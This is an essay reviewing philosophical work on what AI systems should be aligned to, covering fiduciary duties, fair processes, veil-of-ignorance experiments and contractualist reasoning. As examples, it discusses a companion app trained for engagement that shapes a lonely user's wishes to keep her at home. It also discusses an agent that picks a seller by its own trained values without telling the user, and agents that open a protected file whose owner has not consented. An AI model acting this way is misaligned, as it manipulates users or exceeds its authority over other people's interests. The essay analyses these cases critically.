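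Intent alignment can miss the problem whether the operator is the company or the user. The app does what the company wants, and it also does what the user asks, because she says each evening that she would like to keep talking. But the app has helped to produce that wish. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) predicts that people's goals and preferences will increasingly form through their interaction with AI systems. If a system's success is measured by how well it satisfies such preferences, it can succeed by changing them.

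A defender of intent alignment could reply that she also intended to make friends, so an app trying to do what she wants would encourage her to go to the dinner. That is a good reply, but it depends on giving her original plan priority over what she says now, and intent alignment alone provides no rule for when to do that. Gabriel and Keeling's 2024 test for the relationship between user and assistant is more helpful. Under that test, an assistant is aligned with its user when it benefits her when she asks and in the way she expects. She expected the app to keep her company while she settled in, but not to compete with her colleagues for her evenings.

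### What developers owe their users

Lange, a philosopher at LMU Munich who contributed to the 2024 report, builds on Type 4 by arguing that the developer of an assistant like this one is a fiduciary. A fiduciary exercises judgment over another person's important interests when that person cannot adequately protect them. Trustees are the standard example. Developers control how an assistant behaves, while users cannot check whether it is working in their interests and come to rely on it over months.

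These features are not enough, since employers also have discretion over their employees' important interests without being fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also undertake to act for the other person. Lange thinks that a companion app's design amounts to such an undertaking by making the app appear attentive, constant and concerned, and that this can bind the developer even if the terms of service deny it.

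Four duties follow. Loyalty forbids the developer from putting its own interests above the user's. Care requires it to look for harms that build up slowly, such as growing isolation, which the developer can see in its data but the user may not notice. Good faith limits the purposes for which the developer may change the system. Candour requires it to disclose important facts and changes, and not to let an app express a lasting commitment that the developer has no plans to honour.

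Some of Lange's evidence comes from research by De Freitas and colleagues on Replika, a companion app. Active users rated their bond with an AI companion as closer than their bond with their closest human friend. After an undisclosed update changed the companion's behaviour, the share of posts about mental health in the user community rose roughly fivefold. This is good evidence that users are vulnerable to a developer's decisions, and it supports the duty of candour, but it does not show that training for engagement harmed them.

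The duty of loyalty does not depend on such evidence, because a developer can breach it without harming anybody. A trustee who puts a client's money into a business she profits from does wrong even if the investment pays off, since the client could not rely on her judgment. Similarly, a companion app designed to maximise the time people spend on it might do one user good. It would then be hard to say that the developer had gained at the user's expense, as Type 4 requires, but the conflict of interest would remain.

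Loyalty requires more than fairness between parties. A fair balance might let the developer take a little of the user's evening in exchange for some revenue. Under a duty of loyalty, the developer can still make a profit, but it can't make that trade when deciding how the app treats her. It must eliminate the conflict if it can, and otherwise neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for retention from those who design the app's responses. Lange doubts that separation is enough when retention is itself the training target. If the developer can neither eliminate nor neutralise the conflict, it must stop the conflicted activity.

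*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly proposes adding loyalty, and disclosure of whether an agent is acting on the user's behalf, to the helpful, honest and harmless standard. In one example, an AI agent finds its user a phonograph at the best price. The user does not know that the agent chose the seller because of a pledge to end animal cruelty, which matched the values in its training. She has lost no money, and none of the eight types clearly applies, but she might still object that she was not told.

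Good faith may also limit changes meant to benefit users. Suppose the companion's developer decides that long conversations are bad for people, announces a change, and makes the app end them at ten o'clock. The developer loses money, so it has not been disloyal, and users may be better off. Lange would still see a possible wrong, because users never authorised the company to decide how they should live. Changes that the law requires or that protect children are exceptions. For other changes, Lange recommends internal review and, where possible, a setting that users can change. A developer may therefore have to give users a choice even when it is trying to repair harm from its own engagement training.

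Lange addresses only one of the relationships in the four-party account. Loyalty to the landlord, for instance, does nothing for the rejected applicant and could make his position worse. Gabriel and Keeling say that assistants should be loyal to their users, but not too loyal, and how much loyalty is too much depends on everyone else's claims.

### Disproportionate to what?

Every useful assistant favours its user to some degree, so the word "disproportionately" has to separate ordinary helpfulness from misalignment. Gabriel and Keeling acknowledge in the 2024 chapter that the word needs explaining. They think an intuitive sense of proportion will be enough in many cases. At a deeper level, they say, proportion depends on society's principles and ideals, including its views about justice and human rights. These principles must also have the right kind of public support, so they reject the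 idea that proportion is simply a matter of weighing one claim against another.

Broome's theory would supply a measure, the strength of each claim, but it does not say where claims come from. Newey (2022), in *Fairness and close personal relationships*, notes that anyone who understands fairness as proportion has to answer the question of what generates a claim. If Gabriel and Keeling answer that fair principles do, their account threatens to go in a circle. Here is a reconstruction of the problem:

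1. An AI system is misaligned if it favours one party disproportionately.
2. Favour is disproportionate if it exceeds what fair principles allow.
3. Fair principles are those that a fair process produces.
4. A process is fair if it gives the claims of all affected parties their due.
5. What each party's claims are depends on fair principles.

In *On Fairness and Claims*, Patrick Tomlin raises a related difficulty for Broome. If fairness is only the proportional satisfaction of claims, then it cannot help decide who should have which claims, and nobody can have a claim to be treated fairly. Gabriel and Keeling appear to need both, because they want a fair process to settle what each party may claim, and they think the people an AI system affects are entitled to such a process. Broome's theory could help them apply principles once they had some, but it could not be all they mean by fairness.

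The argument is not circular if "claims" means different things in steps 4 and 5. Citizens can have an equal claim to a vote before any law settles how much tax each of them owes. Similarly, everyone an AI system affects could have an equal claim to a say in the principles, and the principles could then settle more specific claims, such as whether a landlord may see an old post about an illness. The first kind of claim would rest on the assumption that people are free and equal, which Gabriel relied on in 2020. Gabriel and Keeling do not draw this distinction in the 2024 chapter, but it is consistent with what they say there.

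It would also let them identify some misalignment before anyone has chosen the principles. No plausible fair process would let a company secretly train an app to keep lonely people at home, and existing standards such as human rights and fiduciary duties already rule out many other abuses. The landlord's assistant is a harder case, because whether it favours her too much by reporting the post depends on what a fair tenant check includes, and reasonable people disagree about that. A developer that has to release both products next month would get a clear answer about the companion app, where it probably needed one least, but would still have to guess whether the assistant should report the post.

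## How fair processes are meant to justify principles

Gabriel and Keeling's answer to cases like the landlord's is that the assistant should follow principles produced by a fair process. In the 2025 abstract they give the conclusion and its main grounds. The argument below is a reconstruction, with step 3 and the reason in step 4 supplied:

1. AI systems affect people who disagree in good faith about what is good and right.
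2. Whoever builds or runs an AI system must be able to justify its operation to the people it affects.
3. A justification that depends on one contested view of the good fails for those who reject that view.
4. People with different views can all have reason to accept principles from a process that treated them fairly.
5. Neither human intentions nor the helpful, honest and harmless standard offers a justification of that kind.
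6. So the right target of alignment is principles that come from a fair process.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Someone who votes for the losing side in an election can accept the result because her vote counted as much as anyone's. Similarly, suppose landlords and tenants had decided together what a tenant check may cover. The developer could then tell a rejected applicant that tenants had as much say in the rule as landlords. He might still think the rule was wrong, but he would have a reason to accept it that didn't depend on sharing the landlord's values.

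### What makes a process fair, and who takes part

Gabriel and Keeling's abstract does not define a fair process. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes their view as requiring agreement on a decision procedure that stakeholders regard as legitimate, rather than on values. On this reading, a system can count as aligned while people still disagree, if the procedure is inclusive, transparent and fair. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025), whose twelve authors include Gabriel, describes parties who deliberate together to reach principles they collectively endorse.

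These descriptions set different standards. A tenant who loses a vote can regard the procedure as legitimate without endorsing the rule, so a majority vote could satisfy LaCroix's description but not the other. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and Keeling favour principles that people actively endorse, which suggests a process with real participation rather than a thought experiment.

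The participants should presumably be the people the system affects. These are mainly landlords and tenants for a tenant check, but nearly everyone for a general assistant. LaCroix argues that alignment gets harder as models become more general and more widely used, because more people with conflicting values have a stake in them and outsiders find them harder to inspect.

Gabriel and Keeling allow principles to vary with the practice, local customs and context, so they can reduce this problem by having, for example, one process for tenant checks and another for medical advice. But a tenant's post about his illness falls under both, so somebody must then decide which process governs it.

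Animals and future people can't take part in a process that affects them. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that a theory based on agreement has trouble explaining many ordinary moral judgments about these groups. Lloyd is criticizing a theory of human psychology, but anyone designing a fair process faces a practical version of the problem, because somebody has to choose who speaks for animals and future people.

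### Three claimed advantages

Gabriel and Keeling claim that their account meets the standard of public justification, supplies more principles than rival accounts, and explains things that those accounts don't.

It is unclear how much of a public justification must come from the process itself. In his 2022 essay, Gabriel held that AI systems governed by norms of justice must also support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst off. A fair vote could still approve a rule that let landlords reject anyone who had ever been ill. If rights forbid that rule, they need a justification other than the vote. One possible solution, again a reconstruction, is to treat basic rights as conditions of a fair process, since people who can lose their homes for being ill do not deliberate as equals.

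In an abstract of their paper, Gabriel and Keeling promise a "complete set" of context-sensitive principles, while in the notice for his January 2025 talk Gabriel promised a "fuller set". The second claim is weaker and easier to defend. People can debate any subject that matters to them, including old posts about illness, and write a rule for it, but they can also deadlock or agree on wording too vague to settle the question.

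The account has an explanatory advantage because it makes sense of intuitions about AI systems and identifies neglected kinds of misalignment, such as a companion app that serves its developer at the user's expense. Most of that advantage comes from considering four parties instead of one. Someone could accept that all these are failures and still want experts to write the principles, so the advantage supports the four-party account more than it supports step 6.

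### Testing the veil of ignorance

Rawls predicted that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose principles that favour the worst off, while Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the overall return. Laura Weidinger and seven colleagues, including Gabriel, tested these predictions for AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and excluded 407, mostly for failing a comprehension test.

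Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees for a cash bonus, with an AI assistant that could help them. The other three players were really bots. Some players had much denser fields than others. The participant chose one of two principles for the assistant: help the players who started worst off, or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and the others chose afterwards.

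After the round, the researchers gave each participant a new position and asked which principle they would choose now. The researchers were most interested in people whose first choice had benefited them but would not in their new position. The table compares participants behind the veil with those who knew their position.

| Study | Version | Recruited | Odds ratio: choosing to help the worst off | Odds ratio: keeping a choice against self-interest |
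|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 239 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | Basic, preregistered | 890 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Live video game | 891 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the people who knew their position chose to help the worst off, about 72% of those behind the veil would. The estimate of 9.3 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect.

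People were also more likely to stick with the choice to help the worst off if they had made it behind the veil. In study 2, 66% of those people kept it when it would put them at a disadvantage, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their position. The veil did not make people more likely to keep the other principle, which 29% kept after choosing it behind the veil and 33% after choosing it knowing their position.

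Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness, more than caution, drove these choices. In study 1, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and less than 3% for political orientation. However, participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just helped the worst off will naturally call that fair. The low figure for politics is more useful to Gabriel and Keeling, because it suggests that people with different political views may choose alike.

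The experiments are good evidence that hiding people's positions changes what they choose in a simple game, but weaker evidence about contested values. Participants did not know their field, but they still knew their moral beliefs, which Gabriel's 2020 version of the veil also hides. They had only two options, although earlier experiments on wealth distribution found support for mixed principles that guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total. They chose alone, without having to persuade anybody, usually in a study that took about eleven minutes.

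Such results also cannot make a principle legitimate, since the rejected applicant would not have taken part or authorised anyone to choose for him. Weidinger and colleagues accept that such evidence cannot settle which procedure is fair. Whoever words the options may also influence the result, because in Study 5 the effect on choices was no longer significant without the verbal descriptions.

### Faulty measures, hidden information and unequal power

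LaCroix traces misalignment to three sources: a system's objective can be a poor substitute for the real goal, people can lack information about the system, and the people it is supposed to serve can want different things. A fair process mainly addresses the third.

LaCroix's main example is predictive policing. Suppose a city fairly agrees that its police should reduce crime. Nobody can measure future crime directly, so the developer trains a model on arrest records, which largely reflect where police have patrolled before. Based on the model's predictions, the city sends more officers to the same districts, where they make more arrests, and the new records appear to confirm the predictions. Better agreement about values would not have prevented this feedback loop.

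Gabriel and Keeling could reply that they are instead asking which principles a system should follow, and that the city can call its policing model misaligned only because it has agreed on a goal that arrests do not accurately measure. This reply is a reconstruction, and it works well against the point about faulty objectives.

It works less well against hidden information. Gabriel and Keeling ask for a justification of how AI systems *operate*, and an applicant who can't check whether the assistant followed the agreed rule lacks that justification. They could add that people in a fair process would probably demand principles that require audits and explanations. LaCroix would have little reason to object, because he has recommended audits, incident reports and independent evaluators alongside public consultation.

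LaCroix also doubts that any real institution can be fully fair, because some participants will have more power, expertise and information than others. For example, a tenants' representative has to rely on a company's engineers to explain what their model can do. In their 2024 chapter, Gabriel and Keeling express hope that developers can make their processes fairer and more participatory. They could make a stronger reply: unequal influence makes a process less fair by their own standard, so LaCroix's objection is a reason to improve real processes rather than abandon the theory. They would still need to say how unequal a process can be before its principles lose their authority.

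### Who controls the process?

In *some notes on value alignment*, Daniel Bashir makes the worry about power more specific. Bashir is writing about Gabriel's earlier papers and admires them, but thinks Gabriel largely sets aside who controls the procedures and who would put the resulting principles into practice. In Bashir's view, the proposal would work if the people in charge were fairly benign and wanted to do the right thing.

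The four-party account offers a partial reply, though Gabriel and Keeling do not make it in their abstract. A company that picks the participants, drafts the options and ignores results it dislikes is favouring itself over users and society. This explains what is wrong with a sham consultation, but stopping one would take law or some other outside pressure.

Bashir also doubts that people with incompatible commitments can share a procedure. Asked whether workers displaced by AI should receive some of the gains from automation, a libertarian may say no because property rights come first, while a socialist may say that everyone should share the benefits. If there is no neutral position between them, it matters even more who controls the procedure.

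Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who defend a similar approach to alignment, think failure to agree is less of a worry than it seems. People can at least negotiate to avoid the worst outcomes and agree fairly on how to compensate someone for a harm. The libertarian and the socialist already live under tax laws that one of them dislikes, and they can accept a vote on automation without agreeing about property.

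This reply does not help with people who think legitimacy has nothing to do with procedure. Bashir borrows an example from the philosopher Yuk Hui, the Chinese idea of *tianxia*, on which a government was legitimate because it fitted a cosmic order. Someone who believed this could accept that other people are his equals, but a fair vote would still give him little reason to accept its result. Gabriel and Keeling could say that any other way of choosing principles would leave more people without a reason to accept them. This is the best reply available, though it is again a reconstruction. With it, they could claim only to justify AI to more people than rival approaches do, not to everyone affected.

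### Principles still need interpreting

Even if everyone agreed on the principles, somebody would have to apply them. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that this takes judgment whenever principles conflict, are too broad for the case, or depend on unclear facts. When a request is ambiguous, for example, a list of principles may permit an assistant to ask a question, give a tentative answer, refuse, or offer something more limited.

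Razeghi relies on figures from *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. The paper took 21 principles from Anthropic's project on a constitution with public input. It used the language model GPT-4o to judge which of two answers each principle favoured. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. Where the principles agreed, human raters in Anthropic's harmlessness data still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time. That second figure probably overstates how arbitrary the raters were, since nobody had asked them to apply those principles and GPT-4o may have misread some cases.

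Training can also change which principles take priority. On the same data, reward models fine-tuned on the raters' choices reversed the raters' order for 14–21% of pairs of principles. Language models then trained with those reward models reversed it for 44–71%. So even if a fair process could settle which of two principles comes first, the finished system might reverse them.

Razeghi adds that developers can miss such changes if they only test a model on answers somebody else has written. The model makes many of its choices while composing its own replies, so testers need to examine those replies too.

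All this counts heavily against a "complete set" of principles, if complete means that they settle every case, but not against a "fuller set". On a reconstruction of their view, Gabriel and Keeling could also reply that a fair process can settle who interprets the principles and how people may appeal, as a constitution sets up courts. Razeghi wants something similar, with records of why one principle overrode another, which fits Schuster and Kilov's call for accountability. Rules for interpreters also need interpreting, so the appeals would matter more than how detailed the rules are.

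### Approximating an agreement case by case

Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, offer a theory of human moral thinking that suggests another way to handle cases the rules were not written for. On this theory, people try to do what everyone affected would agree to, but use shortcuts because working that out takes time and effort. Levine and colleagues apply the idea to AI in their 2025 paper.

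The most accurate and expensive method is to bring the affected people together to negotiate. A cheaper one is for the AI system to simulate their negotiation, and the cheapest is to apply a rule that reflects an earlier agreement. In one formal version, the best arrangement x is the one with the highest product of everyone's gains:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

Each Δu is how much better off a person is with an agreement than without one. The system picks the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses, rather than calculating this ideal directly. A simulated negotiation is therefore worth running when it is likely to improve the result by more than the penalty.

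To test the idea, Levine and colleagues wrote 240 cases for AI agents, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. In half of them, following the usual rule was the right answer. In the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost perfect on both halves but wrote the most text. Models told to follow rules wrote much less but did badly on the second half of the cases. Models told to choose a method based on the stakes and how unusual the case was were generally accurate and wrote an amount in between.

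The result shows that prompting can make a model trade effort for accuracy, but it is weak evidence that the model finds agreements real people would accept, because the researchers decided the right answers themselves, using the same idea of a simulated bargain.

The formula also makes the outcome depend on what each person would get without an agreement. Suppose two people can share £100 if they agree, and value money equally. If neither would get anything without an agreement, the product is highest when each takes £50. If the first person would have £60 anyway, the product becomes (a − 60) × b, where a and b are the first and second person's shares. It is highest when the first person takes £80 and the second takes £20. A landlord with eight other applicants is in a similarly strong position against a tenant with nowhere else to go.

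That may be one reason why *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin's comment on resource-rational contractualism, proposes a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. This version could both identify principles for alignment and guide an AI system's moral reasoning efficiently. Impartial deliberators would have no reason to give the landlord a better deal just because she can wait. The change is compatible with Levine and colleagues' account, which allows other standards in place of the product, including Scanlon's test.

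The main difference from choosing principles in advance is that the AI system may revise or set aside a rule when the rule's purpose no longer applies. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after ten at night. If every affected neighbour has been invited to a New Year's Eve party and has agreed to the noise, a system that treated the rule as a stand-in for their agreement could allow an exception.

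In that example the neighbours really have consented, but the owner of the protected file has not. If the system wrongly predicts what she would say, she loses the protection the rule was meant to give her. Levine and colleagues would reserve real negotiation for new disputes among several parties that need a definite settlement, and would take many rules from democratic processes. Tenant checks seem to call for both. An assistant could simulate what nine applicants would say about old posts, but the developer would still owe them a justification for a rule that none of them helped make.
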